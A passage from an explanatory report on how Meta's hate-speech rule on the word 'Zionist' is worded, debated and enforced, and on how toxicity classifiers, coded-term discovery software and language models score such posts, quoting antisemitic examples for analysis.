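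The type of crime can mislead in the other direction. “Zionists murder children” may refer to air strikes, or it may repeat the medieval accusation that Jews killed Christian children for their blood. A moderator who treated child-killing as a typical charge against an army would miss the second meaning. In “Zionists are war criminals, so keep away from the kosher bakery”, the crime suggests a state, but the advice targets Jews. The draft exception wouldn't protect that post, because it covers attacks based on nationality, not religion or ethnicity. The Board's experts noted that accusations against Israel's government often become a basis for antisemitic hate speech because people associate all Jews with Israel.

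The Oversight Board's reasoning therefore applies only in part. It supports leaving up accusations against Israel's soldiers or government when the writer calls them Zionists, and it gives a moderator some reason to read “war criminals” as a charge against a state. It doesn't help the moderator decide whether “Zionists” means Jews, and the Board didn't claim that it did. The full decision never uses the word “Zionist”, and the Board pointed out in a note to its website summary, *New Decision Sets Out Nuanced Approach to Allow Content Criticizing State Actions*, that the decision doesn't discuss the term. Meta had said publicly that it was seeking guidance on “Zionists are war criminals”, but the cases it referred let the Board avoid the subject.

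### Meta's answer

Meta agreed to restore the Arabic post within seven days. On 22 November 2024 it answered the proposed exception with “Assessing Feasibility”, its label for a recommendation that it hasn't yet accepted or refused. Meta agreed that its policy should distinguish more clearly between attacks on a state and attacks on people, and promised to explore how to do so. It added that it might improve its guidance for escalated posts instead, which is close to the approach the Board had just rejected.

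Less than seven weeks later, Meta rewrote the policy that the exception was meant to amend. Its current hateful-conduct standard contains neither the exception nor the old line that banned writing that all members of a protected group “are ‘criminals’”. The stricter first tier still prohibits calling a protected group violent criminals, such as terrorists or murderers. The second tier now includes allegations of “basic criminality” among its insults.

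Meta's public policy therefore still forbids "All Israelis are criminals" as an insult. Its internal guidance may be looser. The Intercept (2025) obtained training material from January 2025 that allowed all statements about a group's behaviour, qualified or not. One permitted example described immigrants as "all criminals". Meta protects immigrants only from first-tier attacks, so that example alone wouldn't show that the same claim about Israelis is allowed, but The Intercept understood the guidance to cover whole races and ethnic groups.

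“Zionists are war criminals” probably stays up under the current policy, though not for the Board's reasons. If a moderator doesn't treat “Zionists” as a proxy, no rule on hateful conduct applies. If he takes the word to mean Israelis, he must consider the first tier, which doesn't protect a subset that makes up less than half of a group. Meta presumes that a post refers to such a minority unless the writer says otherwise. The Board later asked Meta to reverse that presumption for first-tier attacks, but Meta refused in June 2025, according to *Oversight Board recommendations*, its table of responses. A moderator following the presumption would read the sentence as “some Israelis are war criminals” and leave it up. “All Zionists are war criminals” would come down if “Zionists” meant Israelis, even if the writer was thinking of the army.

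The Board had also asked Meta to publish its internal audits of how accurately reviewers and software enforce the hate-speech policy, in a form that allowed comparison across languages and regions. Meta labelled this “Implementing in Part”. It offered to show the Board global accuracy figures in confidence and to consider a breakdown by language and region. In its report for the second half of 2024, Meta said it was still compiling an overview for the Board of enforcement accuracy across its policies.

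In June 2026 Meta's table listed both recommendations as “In progress”. That is weak evidence that work on them was continuing, because the table also gave that status to two recommendations on researchers' data access that Meta had marked complete in its report for the second half of 2025. Even if Meta does everything it offered on the audits, the public won't see how often its reviewers and classifiers mistake accusations against an army for attacks on a people.

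## Does the Meta rule remove political speech, and is it enforced?

No accuracy audits have been published, so people outside Meta have had to base their arguments about the July 2024 rule on its wording and their own tests of what stays up. Palestinian rights groups and their allies say the rule suppresses political speech. Several large Jewish organisations welcomed it, and some now complain that Meta leaves up too much antisemitism.

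Critics of the rule make two objections, often together. The first is that the rule is wrong as written because it protects people who hold a political belief. The second is that reviewers and software will apply even a reasonable rule too widely. Readers can check much of the first objection against the text of the rule, but testing the second requires evidence about posts that Meta has removed.

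### The critics' case

In February 2024, before Meta had decided on the rule, 73 civil society organisations wrote to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to Novara Media, they included Amnesty International, the Committee to Protect Journalists and several Jewish and Israeli human rights groups. They argued that “Zionist” can't be separated from the ideology of Zionism, and that both terms are distinct from Jewish and Israeli identities. The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh reprinted that part of the letter in its bulletin *Digital Rights Weekly Update 9* (2024).

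The organisations predicted that the change would stop Palestinians from “sharing their daily experiences and histories with the world”, Bhuiyan and Paul reported. The organisations' examples included a photograph of the keys to a grandparent's house that was lost when “Zionist militias” attacked in 1948, and evidence of genocidal acts in Gaza authorised by an Israeli cabinet that includes members of the Religious Zionist Party. They also thought Jewish users would be unable to discuss their own relationship to Zionism.

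The rule Meta adopted five months later allows all of these posts. A caption about militias in 1948, the name of a political party, and a Jewish user's explanation of why she stopped being a Zionist contain none of the five kinds of attack on Meta's list.

The organisations were writing about a proposal that could have become a much broader rule than the one Meta adopted. Amnesty International's *Global*, also written about the proposal, warned against a “blanket ban” on criticising Zionism or Zionists. Global Voices' *Tech giants criticized for silencing Pro-Palestinian narratives* (2024) quotes a petition, signed by more than 52,000 people, accusing Meta of “shutting down conversations involving the term ‘Zionist’”. Meta didn't adopt a blanket ban, so these warnings don't describe the rule well.

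Two days after Meta announced the final text, 7amleh, Jewish Voice for Peace and fifteen other organisations responded in 7amleh's *Digital Rights Advocates Share Concern over Meta’s Updated Hate Speech Policy* (2024). They conceded that the rule was “not a complete conflation of Zionism and Judaism” but called it “dangerously close”, and feared a “slippery slope” towards wider censorship of Palestinians and their allies. They also complained that Meta had failed to remove hate speech against Palestinians, partly because it had no effective software for detecting hostile speech in Hebrew. Most of these objections concern how Meta enforces its rules.

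Two digital rights groups objected on principle. Access Now's *Meta is revisiting its hate speech policy on Zionism* argued that Zionism isn't an inherent characteristic like race, and that Meta's own policy protects people, not concepts. Mohamad Najem, who runs the Lebanese group SMEX, asked in its *Laying the Ground for Further Repression of Palestine’s Supporters* why socialism, capitalism and political Islam don't get the same protection.

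Meta can answer that it never made Zionism a protected characteristic, since users may still call Zionists fools. But a narrower version of Najem's question remains, because Facebook allows “Socialists are pigs” and removes “Zionists are pigs”, even if the user is thinking of Zionists' politics. Meta justifies the difference by saying that “Zionist” in such attacks often stands in for “Jew”, while “socialist” hardly ever does, but it gave no figure for how often this happens.

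### The posts Meta showed its critics

During the consultation, Meta showed outside groups hypothetical posts and asked whether it should remove them. The Intercept's *Meta Considering Increased Censorship of the Word “Zionist”* (2024) printed four of them. The second column shows how the rule Meta later adopted would apply to each.

| Sample post | Result under the July 2024 rule |
|---|---|
| “I don't like Zionists” | Stays up, because dislike isn't on the list |
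| “No Zionists allowed at tonight's meeting of the Progressive Student Association” | Stays up unless the context points to Jews or Israelis |
| “Zionists are war criminals, just look at what's happening in Gaza” | Left open until the Oversight Board gave guidance |
| “A coalition of Zionists, Americans and Europeans tries to rule the world” | Probably comes down as a claim about running the world |

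Peter Stern, who manages Meta's relations with outside groups on content policy, told Nadim Nashif, the director of 7amleh, that the post about the coalition might be hateful because it expressed conspiratorial thinking about Jews. Nashif objected to removing it, saying that people should be able to criticise the alignment of American, European and Israeli foreign policy.

He has a point about this sentence. In the old myth, Jews secretly control other people's governments. Here the Zionists are one of three partners, which sounds more like a complaint about an alliance in which “Zionists” means Israel. Meta's entry on “running the world” doesn't distinguish an alliance from secret control of governments, so a moderator would probably remove the post. The post is a better example of political speech at risk from Meta's wording than anything in the 73 organisations' letter.

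Brendan McGeever, who lectures at the Birkbeck Institute for the Study of Antisemitism in London, told Novara Media that Meta hadn't explained “denials of existence”. He thought some people would apply the phrase to a call for equality for everyone within a single state. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover that call, because the call proposes a constitutional arrangement and doesn't attack Zionists as people. But the phrase is so vague that it is easy to apply to the wrong posts.

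McGeever would have preferred Meta to rely on an existing framework such as the Jerusalem Declaration, which he signed. That would have protected more political speech. It would also have required moderators to judge the context of every comparison with pigs or vermin, which they don't have to do under Meta's list.

### The supporters' case

Supporters of the rule argue that the word "Zionist" lets people repeat forbidden attacks on Jews and deny having done so. Mira Fox wrote in The Forward's *In groundbreaking new policy, Facebook says calling someone a ‘Zionist pig’* that bad actors had found “plausible deniability” in the word. She thought it had always been obvious that calling Zionists pigs, or saying they pull the strings of the world's media, was antisemitic, and she asked why Meta had taken so long.

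Deborah Lipstadt, then the US envoy against antisemitism, welcomed Meta's recognition of the “widespread use of ‘Zionists’ as a cover for expressing hatred of Jews”, according to Israel National News. In the same report, Ronald Lauder, president of the World Jewish Congress, praised Meta for acting against people who “mask their hatred of Jews”.

The deniability argument is stronger for claims about secret control of the media than for “pig”. Fox calls the point “obvious” but overlooks speakers who would call any politician they despised a pig.

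The chief executive of the American Jewish Committee denied in The Forward that the rule was a ploy to suppress criticism of Israel's government, which he said users could “continue to freely criticize”. He was right about nearly all such criticism. But he also said the rule bans dehumanising comparisons, calls for harm and denials of existence “if used as a proxy for Jews or Israelis”. This makes the rule sound narrower than it is, because moderators don't need separate evidence that “Zionist” means Jews or Israelis when a post makes one of the attacks Meta lists.

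He gave the example of TikTok posts calling the Western media a “Zionist propaganda machine”, and said they were clearly peddling the conspiracy theory of secret Jewish power. Some of the people who write this surely are, but others think that Western newspapers report the war from Israel's side, a common political complaint. A Meta moderator could remove both groups' posts as claims about media control.

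Other supporters described the rule too broadly, without accounting for the ordinary insults that Meta leaves up. CyberWell (2024) claimed in its press release headline that Meta had recognised attacking “Zionists” as “Akin to Attacking ‘Jews’”. According to The Daily Dot's *Meta launches crackdown on use of ‘Zionist’* (2024), the campaign group StopAntisemitism called “Zionist” “a clear proxy for hate speech”.

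CyberWell's reading matters in practice because CyberWell is one of Meta's “trusted partners” and reports posts to moderators. It selects those posts using the IHRA definition, which covers more than Meta's rule. It also said it would work to ensure Meta's moderation tools are trained to keep such posts off the platform. If reviewers accepted its reports without checking them against Meta's list, they would remove some posts that the rule permits.

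### The dispute over lobbying

Yasmine Taeb of MPower Change, a Muslim advocacy group, told The Intercept in February 2024 that the ADL and the American Jewish Committee had lobbied Meta to restrict the word. Meta spokesman Corey Chambliss replied, “We did not initiate this policy development at the behest of any outside group.”

The supporters' own statements support much of what Taeb said. According to Israel National News, the World Jewish Congress called the rule a landmark that followed “years of advocacy” by the Congress, its affiliated communities and other organisations. The American Jewish Committee (2024) said it had consulted with Meta on antisemitism for several years and had taken part in the Policy Forum. Lipstadt's office had brought Meta and other companies to a symposium on online antisemitism the month before the announcement.

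There is less evidence about the ADL. Its chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, told The Washington Post (2024) that he hadn't been consulted on the potential change. His statement doesn't confirm Taeb's account, though he could still have asked Meta to treat the word more strictly before the review began.

In an email inviting organisations to comment, Meta said it was reviewing the policy in light of content that “users and stakeholders have recently reported”, without naming the stakeholders. So by Meta's own account, outside complaints played some part. Whether that counts as acting at someone's behest depends mostly on how the phrase is defined.

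In their July statement, 7amleh and its partners accused Meta's executives of giving in to groups that wanted the company to adopt the IHRA definition. The rule Meta adopted doesn't fit that accusation very well. Users can still write that Israel is a racist endeavour, which the IHRA definition lists as an example of antisemitism. They can also still post “I don't like Zionists” or say that Zionists aren't allowed at a student meeting, two of the posts that critics feared in February Meta would ban. Those critics were lobbying Meta too, and may have helped keep such posts allowed, unless Meta never seriously meant to ban them.

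### Wrongful removals

The prediction that Meta will apply the rule too widely rests mainly on the company's past moderation. In 2022 the consultancy BSR completed a review, commissioned by Meta, of the company's moderation in Israel and Palestine. According to Access Now, the review found that Meta's approach to Palestinian content was biased and violated users' right to free expression. In a later report, Human Rights Watch criticised “undue restrictions on peaceful content in support of Palestine”, but acknowledged that Meta allows a significant amount of pro-Palestinian expression.

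Both investigations give good reason to expect mistakes on this subject, but they took place before July 2024, so they can't show how moderators apply a rule that didn't yet exist. Not all such removals involve hate speech. In May 2024 several pro-Palestinian student groups said Meta had frozen their accounts. According to the Daily Dot, Meta said this was because the groups had shared, supported or followed people covered by another policy. Governments also ask for removals. A civil society statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022) said an Israeli cyber unit sent Meta tens of thousands of requests a year, and that Meta had historically complied with around 90% of them.

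Complaints continued after Meta adopted the rule. ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), a joint letter from twelve organisations dated 30 October, accused Meta of “disproportionate over-moderation of Palestine-related content”. Many posts in that category never mention Zionists. To document a wrongful removal under the July 2024 rule, a critic would have to produce the post and Meta's reason for removing it, and show that the rule allowed the post. So the case for expecting wrongful removals still depends largely on older evidence about a wider class of posts.

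In one well-documented case, by contrast, Meta left a post up. A Facebook page had shared a Canadian community organisation's post condemning “Zionist Israeli occupiers” and the “senseless slaughter” of Palestinians. A user reported it, and Meta closed the report automatically. When the user appealed, an automated tool led Meta to close the appeal without human review, according to the Oversight Board. Meta was still using its narrower old rule, but the post should stay up under the current rule too, because “Zionist Israeli occupiers” contains none of the attacks added in July 2024. The lack of human review is less reassuring, because software could close a justified complaint in the same way.

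Wrongful removals have affected Jewish users too. In July 2026 Benjamin Good, Meta's director of content policy, gave evidence to Australia's Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports that he had heard from Jewish communities whose posts against antisemitism Meta's systems had removed after 7 October 2023. The rule on “Zionist” can lead to the same mistake, because a post that quotes “Zionists are vermin” to condemn it contains one of the comparisons that the software looks for.

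### The change to user reports in January 2025

Before January 2025, Meta's software looked for hate speech of all kinds and could act before anyone reported it. Meta then reserved most of this proactive detection for severe violations, which the ADL listed as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For less severe violations, Meta now relies mainly on user reports. Meta said it made the change to reduce wrongful removals.

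The change partly addresses an objection from Abed Ayoub of the American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee, who complained in February 2024 that Meta's systems flag posts and “there is no human review until it's too late”. With less scanning, Meta is less likely to remove an angry post about Zionists that nobody has reported.

For the same reason, a coded post is more likely to stay up, especially among people who agree with it. Members of a group of conspiracy theorists are unlikely to report the claim that Zionists run the banks. Under a news story about the war, where opponents read each other's comments, users may report many insults that the rule permits, and reviewers would have to reject those reports.

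According to The Jerusalem Post, Meta removed 5.8 million items from Facebook as hate speech between October and December 2024, and acted on 1.2 million items of hateful conduct there between July and September 2025, a fall of 79%. When the royal commissioner, Virginia Bell, asked for a plausible explanation, Good answered, “I truly don't know, and I don't want to speculate.”

Removals may have fallen because Meta was searching less for hate speech and had shortened its list of prohibited content, so some posts that broke the rules in 2024 were allowed in 2025. Part of the fall may also come from Meta making fewer wrongful removals, as it intended. The difference of 4.6 million items is therefore not a count of missed violations, and it includes attacks on every protected group.

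When Meta announced the change, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, projected that it could lead to 277 million more harmful posts a year on Facebook and Instagram, according to NYU's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*. The projection includes no separate estimate for posts about Zionists.

Meta was also shifting work to a user reporting system that already had a poor reputation. The ADL said Facebook and Instagram had acted on none of the antisemitic posts it had recently reported as an ordinary user. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta made it needlessly difficult to report illegal content on Facebook.

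### What Meta leaves up

In January and February 2026, ADL researchers used Instagram's ordinary reporting system to report 150 accounts and 103 posts linked to white supremacist networks, organisations that the US designates as terrorist, and sellers of Nazi merchandise. Instagram removed 11 accounts and 8 posts, leaving up 93% of what they reported, according to Jewish Insider's *Instagram fails to remove nearly all reported extremist content* (2026). The ADL said that in 20 cases Instagram replied that it lacked the capacity to review the report.

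Meta answered that it had removed “over two-thirds” of these accounts and posts before the ADL published its findings in April, and that some of the others didn't break its rules. The ADL said its own figure covered the two weeks after each report.

Both figures can be correct, in which case Instagram removed 19 items within two weeks and at least 150 more before publication. That is much better than leaving 93% up, but still slow for posts that attract most of their readers in the first few days. Meta didn't say whether ordinary review eventually reached the reports or something else drew its attention to them. Publicity can draw Meta's attention. In March, the Instagram account of a fake, AI-generated rabbi, which had more than 1.4 million followers, went offline after complaints from Jewish groups and a member of Congress.

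In *How Meta's Content Moderation Practices Risk Turning Instagram into a Hub*, the ADL also blames Meta's January 2025 changes for a “dramatic increase of antisemitism and extremism” on its platforms, “at least as it relates to certain populations”. Nick Fuentes, a white supremacist whom Instagram banned in 2021, wrote in May 2025 that it had “stopped taking my clips down”. He had good reason to boast, though he was also in a position to know whether his clips were being removed.

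Good rejected the claim that the changes had produced more antisemitic content. A rise after January 2025 wouldn't prove him wrong, because antisemitic posting also rises and falls with events, as in the Indiana tweets from 2021. Researchers would need to compare Meta's platforms with others over the same period to separate the effect of its policy from that of the news.

A Danish test used posts closer to those that the rule on “Zionist” covers. AKVAH, the Danish Jewish community's unit for recording antisemitic incidents, reported 116 antisemitic items on Facebook and 118 on TikTok between August and December 2025. It took the Facebook items from public comment threads, mostly under posts by politicians and news media, and identified them using Meta's rules. AKVAH's *Tech-giganternes manglende moderation af antisemitisk indhold* (2026) found that the platforms removed less than half of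 the reported items.

AKVAH picked its items by hand, so the result isn't an estimate for Facebook as a whole. It found that both platforms removed a larger share of the content it reported as illegal than of the content it reported as breaking their own rules. AKVAH used legal complaints for the most serious posts, which reviewers should remove more often anyway, though companies may also worry more about legal complaints.

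None of these headline figures is specific to posts about “Zionists”. The ADL chose items by their links to extremists, while AKVAH sorted its own into potentially illegal, rule-breaking and coded content. AKVAH found that the platforms failed to consistently remove explicit attacks on Jews, including direct threats. Meta is unlikely to do better with attacks on “Zionists”, because a reviewer first has to work out whether the rule applies.

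## How do toxicity classifiers score posts about “Zionists”?

Much of platforms' moderation software consists of toxicity classifiers, models that score how abusive a text is. Outsiders can seldom test platforms' internal classifiers, so much of the public research concerns Perspective, a free service from Google and its Jigsaw unit. The New York Times and Reddit, among others, have used it on readers' comments.

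### From a post to a removal

To train a toxicity classifier, a developer first collects many texts that people have labelled. For Perspective, crowdworkers applied a short definition, under which a comment is toxic if it is “rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable” and likely to make people leave a discussion. Several people labelled each comment, and the developers combined their answers. During training, the model predicts a score for each comment, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (weights) to bring the prediction closer to the label. After enough adjustments, the model can score comments that nobody has labelled.

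In the simplest kind of classifier, every word has one weight. The classifier adds the weights of the words in a post to a starting value, which gives a total z, and converts z into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the starting value is −3. “Damn” and “killed” each have a weight of 2 because they often appeared in abusive comments, “Zionists” has a weight of 1, and every other word has a weight of 0. “Damn the Zionists, they killed my neighbours” has a total of 2 and scores 0.88. “Zionists have quietly guided Europe's banks since the Middle Ages” has a total of −2 and scores 0.12.

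The website's operator chooses a threshold and decides what happens to posts that score above it. At a threshold of 0.7, automatic deletion would remove the curse and leave the claim about banks. Meta's rule on “Zionist” requires the opposite. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch the claim, but also a great many harmless posts. If posts scoring above 0.7 went to a moderator instead of being deleted, the curse would probably stay up, but no moderator would see the claim about banks.

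Perspective is more capable than this example because it uses neural networks, which take account of the words around each word. But it can recognise a polite conspiracy theory as toxic only if the people who labelled its training data did. *How toxic is antisemitism?* (Mihaljević and Steffen, 2023) quotes a comment from that data about “occultist blood suckers”, which claims that “the zionists” wanted Hillary Clinton to win so as to start a third world war. Fifty-four crowdworkers gave it an average toxicity of 0.33. They may have been following a definition that is mostly about rudeness.

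### Comments that mention Jews or Israel

The opposite error is common when a comment mentions Jews or Israel. In *Algorithms Against Antisemitism?*, Steffen, Pustet and Mihaljević (2024) ran Perspective on about 57,000 English, French and German comments that experts had labelled for the Decoding Antisemitism project. Besides toxicity, Perspective scores “identity attack”, meaning negative or hateful comments about someone because of their identity. The table shows the median identity-attack scores.

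| Comments | No mention of Jews or Israel | Mention of Jews or Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Not antisemitic | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Antisemitic | 0.49 | 0.64 |

A typical harmless comment that mentioned Jews or Israel scored higher than a typical antisemitic comment that mentioned neither. Three-quarters of the antisemitic comments scored below 0.5 for toxicity.

Some of the individual scores are hard to defend. “Stop evicting and killing Palestinians” scored 0.88 for identity attack, while an accusation in the same comment that Israel was acting “for a land grab and power” scored only 0.04. Another comment, saying that Jews need their own state, scored 0.80. These examples show that an angry political comment can score high whichever side its writer is on, but not how often such errors occur, because Steffen and colleagues picked them for being striking.

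In their earlier study, Mihaljević and Steffen added “#Juden” (“#Jews”) or “#Israel” to the end of 679 German posts to test whether the words themselves raise the scores. Comparing different comments can't prove this, because people who mention Israel may also write more angrily. On average, “#Juden” raised the identity-attack score by 0.2 and “#Israel” by 0.13. The additions hardly affected posts of more than 2,000 characters but could raise the score of a short post by as much as 0.7.

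Crude wording also raises toxicity scores. In *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse*, Mustafa, Dupart and colleagues (2025) found that Perspective tended to give anti-Muslim posts, collected mainly from extremist sites, higher scores than antisemitic posts. They point out that many anti-Muslim terms are words altered to include an insult, whereas antisemitic code includes words such as “control” that also have harmless uses.

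### The German study

The 679 posts came from a set of 3,642 published during the COVID-19 pandemic, about 3,200 on Telegram and 400 on Twitter. Nine researchers labelled them for antisemitism, using the IHRA definition with additions for the pandemic. They also recorded whether each post supported antisemitism, criticised it or did neither.

Perspective gave the posts labelled antisemitic a median identity-attack score of 0.70, compared with 0.33 for the rest. This gap makes Perspective look better at detecting antisemitism than it was, because the antisemitic group apparently includes posts that criticise antisemitism. Those posts make up about a quarter of the group and scored highest on every measure except threat.

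Perspective could badly misjudge a writer's stance. In the study, it gave a sentence describing the Holocaust as unique in its contempt for humanity a score of 0.93 for identity attack, but gave “The Holocaust did not happen” a score of 0.07.

Stance may not explain the whole difference between the groups. Nearly all the critical posts were tweets, which are short, and many condemned protesters who had compared pandemic restrictions to Nazi persecution. Perspective's scores may reflect the length and the mentions of Nazis as much as the criticism. In either case, a moderator relying on the scores would remove too many of these posts.

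In the same study, posts that attacked Jews openly had a median identity-attack score of 0.83. The median was 0.53 for posts with “encoded” antisemitism, which used antisemitic stereotypes against bankers, Bill Gates or other supposed elites without mentioning Jews or Israel. Mihaljević and Steffen don't give separate scores for posts that originally contained “Zionist”, but they did test replacing “Jew” with “Zionist”.

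### Swapping “Jew” for “Zionist”

A substitution test changes only the group word in a sentence and checks whether the system's output changes. Mihaljević and Steffen ran one on 89 posts that were openly antisemitic and approved of antisemitism. They replaced the words for Jews with “Zionist”, and in separate versions with “Globalist” and “satanist Freemason”. They also changed compounds, such as “Judenschwein” (“Jewish pig”), which became “Zionistenschwein”. The table shows how many of the 89 posts scored above 0.5.

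| Word used for Jews | Identity attack | Toxicity | Severe toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 85 | 69 | 60 |
| “Zionist” | 84 | 59 | 50 |
| “Globalist” | 73 | 49 | 38 |
| “satanist Freemason” | 86 | 76 | 67 |

A website that removed posts scoring above 0.5 for toxicity would have missed ten more posts after the change to “Zionist”, but only one more if it had used the identity attack score instead. With “globalist”, it would have missed more posts on every measure. “Satanist Freemason” raised the scores, probably because “satanist” is itself an insult.

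Mihaljević and Steffen conclude that antisemites can evade Perspective fairly easily by using code words. For “Zionist”, this is true of Perspective's toxicity score but hardly of its identity attack score. The counts don't show which posts fell below the threshold. If one of those posts said only that Jews were stupid, a lower score after replacing “Jews” with “Zionists” would be correct under Meta's rule, which lets users call Zionists stupid.

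The nearly unchanged identity-attack figure has two possible explanations. The rest of each post may have led Perspective to treat “Zionist” as meaning “Jew”. Or Perspective may treat “Zionist” as an identity word wherever it appears, in which case it would also give high scores to ordinary political posts about Zionists. A test would have to start with political posts as well as antisemitic ones to distinguish these explanations, and no published test seems to do so.

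Researchers often test for bias by swapping one group's name for another in the same sentence. If “Christians are moving into our street” gets a low score, “Muslims are moving into our street” should get one too. Scores for “Jews” and “Zionists” shouldn't always be expected to match, because a platform may protect one group and not the other. A fair test has to specify the correct verdict for each version in advance. The table gives these verdicts for three invented sentences under Meta's rule.

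| Sentence | With “Jews” | With “Zionists” |
|---|---|---|
| “___ have run Europe's banks since the Middle Ages.” | Remove | Remove |
| “___ are fools.” | Remove | Keep |
| “___ are meeting in the library at six.” | Keep | Keep |

To get every sentence right, a classifier has to consider the group word and the claim together. It would get “Zionists are fools” wrong if it treated “Zionists” and “Jews” as synonyms, and it might miss the claim about banks if it treated “Zionists” as just another political label.

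A classifier that scored every test sentence like these correctly could still misjudge real posts, because many depend on context outside the text. Testers would also have to agree on the right answer for an ambiguous sentence such as “Zionists own the newspapers” before using it in a test.

### Classifiers trained to find antisemitism

A classifier trained on examples of antisemitism should do better than one trained on rudeness. Steffen and colleagues further trained two existing language models to detect antisemitism, using about 18,500 of the labelled English comments from Decoding Antisemitism. One was a small, openly available model of the same type as Google's 2018 model BERT. The other was GPT-3.5, a much larger OpenAI model that is now old.

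On comments they hadn't seen, the smaller model found 65% of the antisemitic ones and GPT-3.5 found 79%. About three-quarters of the comments each model flagged were antisemitic. At those rates, in a thread of 1,000 comments with 100 antisemitic ones, the smaller model would miss 35 and wrongly flag 22. Both models had lower F1 scores for the antisemitic class on unfamiliar material.

| Test material | Smaller model | GPT-3.5 |
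|---|---|---|
| Comments similar to the training data | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Comments on two new events | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| The Indiana tweets | 0.53 | 0.70 |

Part of the drop on the Indiana tweets comes from vocabulary. “ZioNazi”, one of the Indiana search terms, appears in only about 20 of the project's English comments. The Indiana annotators could also use a tweet's context, whereas Steffen and colleagues left out comments that were antisemitic only in context, because a model given one comment at a time can't identify them. Many posts about “Zionists” are antisemitic only in context, so the results for the project's own comments probably overstate how well these models would classify posts that use the word.

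The project's annotators labelled comments using a scheme based on the IHRA definition, and “apartheid” was among the words that best distinguished the comments they labelled antisemitic. A classifier trained on those labels could learn to associate the word with antisemitism and give a high score to “The Zionists have built an apartheid state”, which Meta's rule allows.

### The closure of Perspective

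Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. It stopped taking access requests in February 2026 and isn't offering direct help with moving to another service.

For websites, the obvious replacements are newer classifiers and language models that apply a written policy. Researchers also lose a common measuring instrument. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem. The head of the Decoding Antisemitism project argues in the newsletter *Decoding Hate* that automated filters mostly miss coded hate anyway, and that the closure removes the baseline for measuring even open hate. Unless Jigsaw releases the models, nobody can repeat the test on the 89 German posts or extend it to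 political ones.

### Finding new code words

Any trained classifier has trouble with code words that weren't in its training data. *Coded Term Discovery for Online Hate Speech Detection*, by Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues, describes software that researchers at American University in Washington developed to find these words. It relies on the idea that people use a new code word in much the same contexts as the old ones. The most successful version works in five steps.

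1. The researchers chose 16 known terms, including “Rothschild”, “Cabal” and “Zionist”, and collected 659 posts containing them from lightly moderated sites popular with extremists.
2. The software listed the two- and three-word phrases in those posts. It kept phrases that were prominent in a particular post but uncommon in the rest, and from these took the 200 most frequent.
3. It removed the original search terms and every phrase containing “jew”, “kike” or “zionist”, on the grounds that these phrases weren't coded. Along with the removal of duplicates, this left 94.
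4. A version of BERT, trained further on 56,000 similar posts, turned each phrase and its surrounding words into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning. Phrases used in similar contexts have similar embeddings. The software compared each new phrase with 14 of the known terms and flagged those with the highest average similarity.
5. People checked the results against glossaries and web searches.

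The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

By the researchers' standard, 29 of the 94 phrases were antisemitic. The software flagged 83% of them, and 63% of all the phrases it flagged were antisemitic, which works out to about 24 correct flags and 14 mistakes. The correct flags included “white genocide” and “kazarian mafia”, and the mistakes included “new york city” and “big part”, which had only appeared near antisemitic language.

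According to an early version of the paper, *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media* (Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024), the checkers searched Google for each unfamiliar phrase, both alone and with the word “antisemitism” added. The checkers counted the phrase as antisemitic if the first page of results linked it to antisemitism. This standard was lenient, because adding the word to the search makes such a link easier to find.

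Melillo, Emami and colleagues compared the software with human researchers in *Seeking optimal Human/Machine collaborative practice in antisemitic terminology detection*. One team used only people, one used only software, and a third had a person check the software's suggestions. The software team produced 815 terms. Three reviewers discarded all but 129, and the judges considered 15 of those to be new, frequent antisemitic terms. The mixed team submitted 40 terms, of which 12 met that standard, and had the best F1 score. The human and software teams found none of the same terms, which is a good argument for using both.

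This method doesn't help much with “Zionist”. It excludes single words, which the researchers couldn't yet filter well, and it discards any longer phrase containing “zionist” because they treated the word as an open reference to Jews. That assumption may be reasonable on sites full of neo-Nazis, but it leaves out the word's political use.

Removing these filters wouldn't solve the problem. The software averages a phrase's embeddings across all the posts that contain it, then classifies the phrase as a whole. This works for a new expression that nearly everyone uses in the same way. For “Zionist”, the average would mix posts about Israeli politics with posts about secret Jewish power, and a moderator needs to know which kind each post is. An embedding of the word in a single post might help tell them apart, but someone would have to train a classifier on examples of both uses.

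Kikkisetti and colleagues also report that using the coded terms greatly improves a classifier. They tested one model that classified whole posts, another that used the coded terms and the words around them, and a combined system that flagged a post if either model did. They report a precision of 0.92 for the combined system and 0.73 for the coded-term model. These figures can't both be right, because the combined system flags everything the coded-term model flags, including the posts it flags wrongly. Even if the combined system found every antisemitic post, its precision could be no higher than about 0.74. Flagging every post would have given a precision of 0.72, since 72% of the test posts were antisemitic.

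In The Conversation's *Uncovering coded antisemitism online takes both human expertise and AI automation* (2026), three of the researchers use “globalist” as an example of a word with a double meaning and say that machines can't interpret slang and context without people. “Skype” was a clearer example in their competition. Some extremists began using it for Jews in 2016 because it resembles “kike”. It was one of 24 search terms and brought in 45% of the 47,186 posts, but nearly all of those posts were about the video-calling app. All three teams gave up on them and lost little, because hardly anyone still used the coded sense. A platform that ignored “Zionist” in the same way, however, would miss a great deal of antisemitism.

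## Can a language model apply a written rule about “Zionists”?

A platform can write its rule in words and have a large language model apply it to each post, instead of training a classifier on labelled posts. The rule can specify that “Zionists” sometimes means Jews and sometimes doesn't, which a list of code words can't do. Researchers have mostly tested this approach with the IHRA definition. The models' classifications usually matched those of trained annotators, but the models also flagged some ordinary criticism of Israel.

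### From labelled examples to a written rule

A trained classifier's rule exists only in the labels on its training posts. If it has learned from those labels to flag “apartheid”, its developer can't simply delete that rule from the model, but has to relabel posts and train it again.

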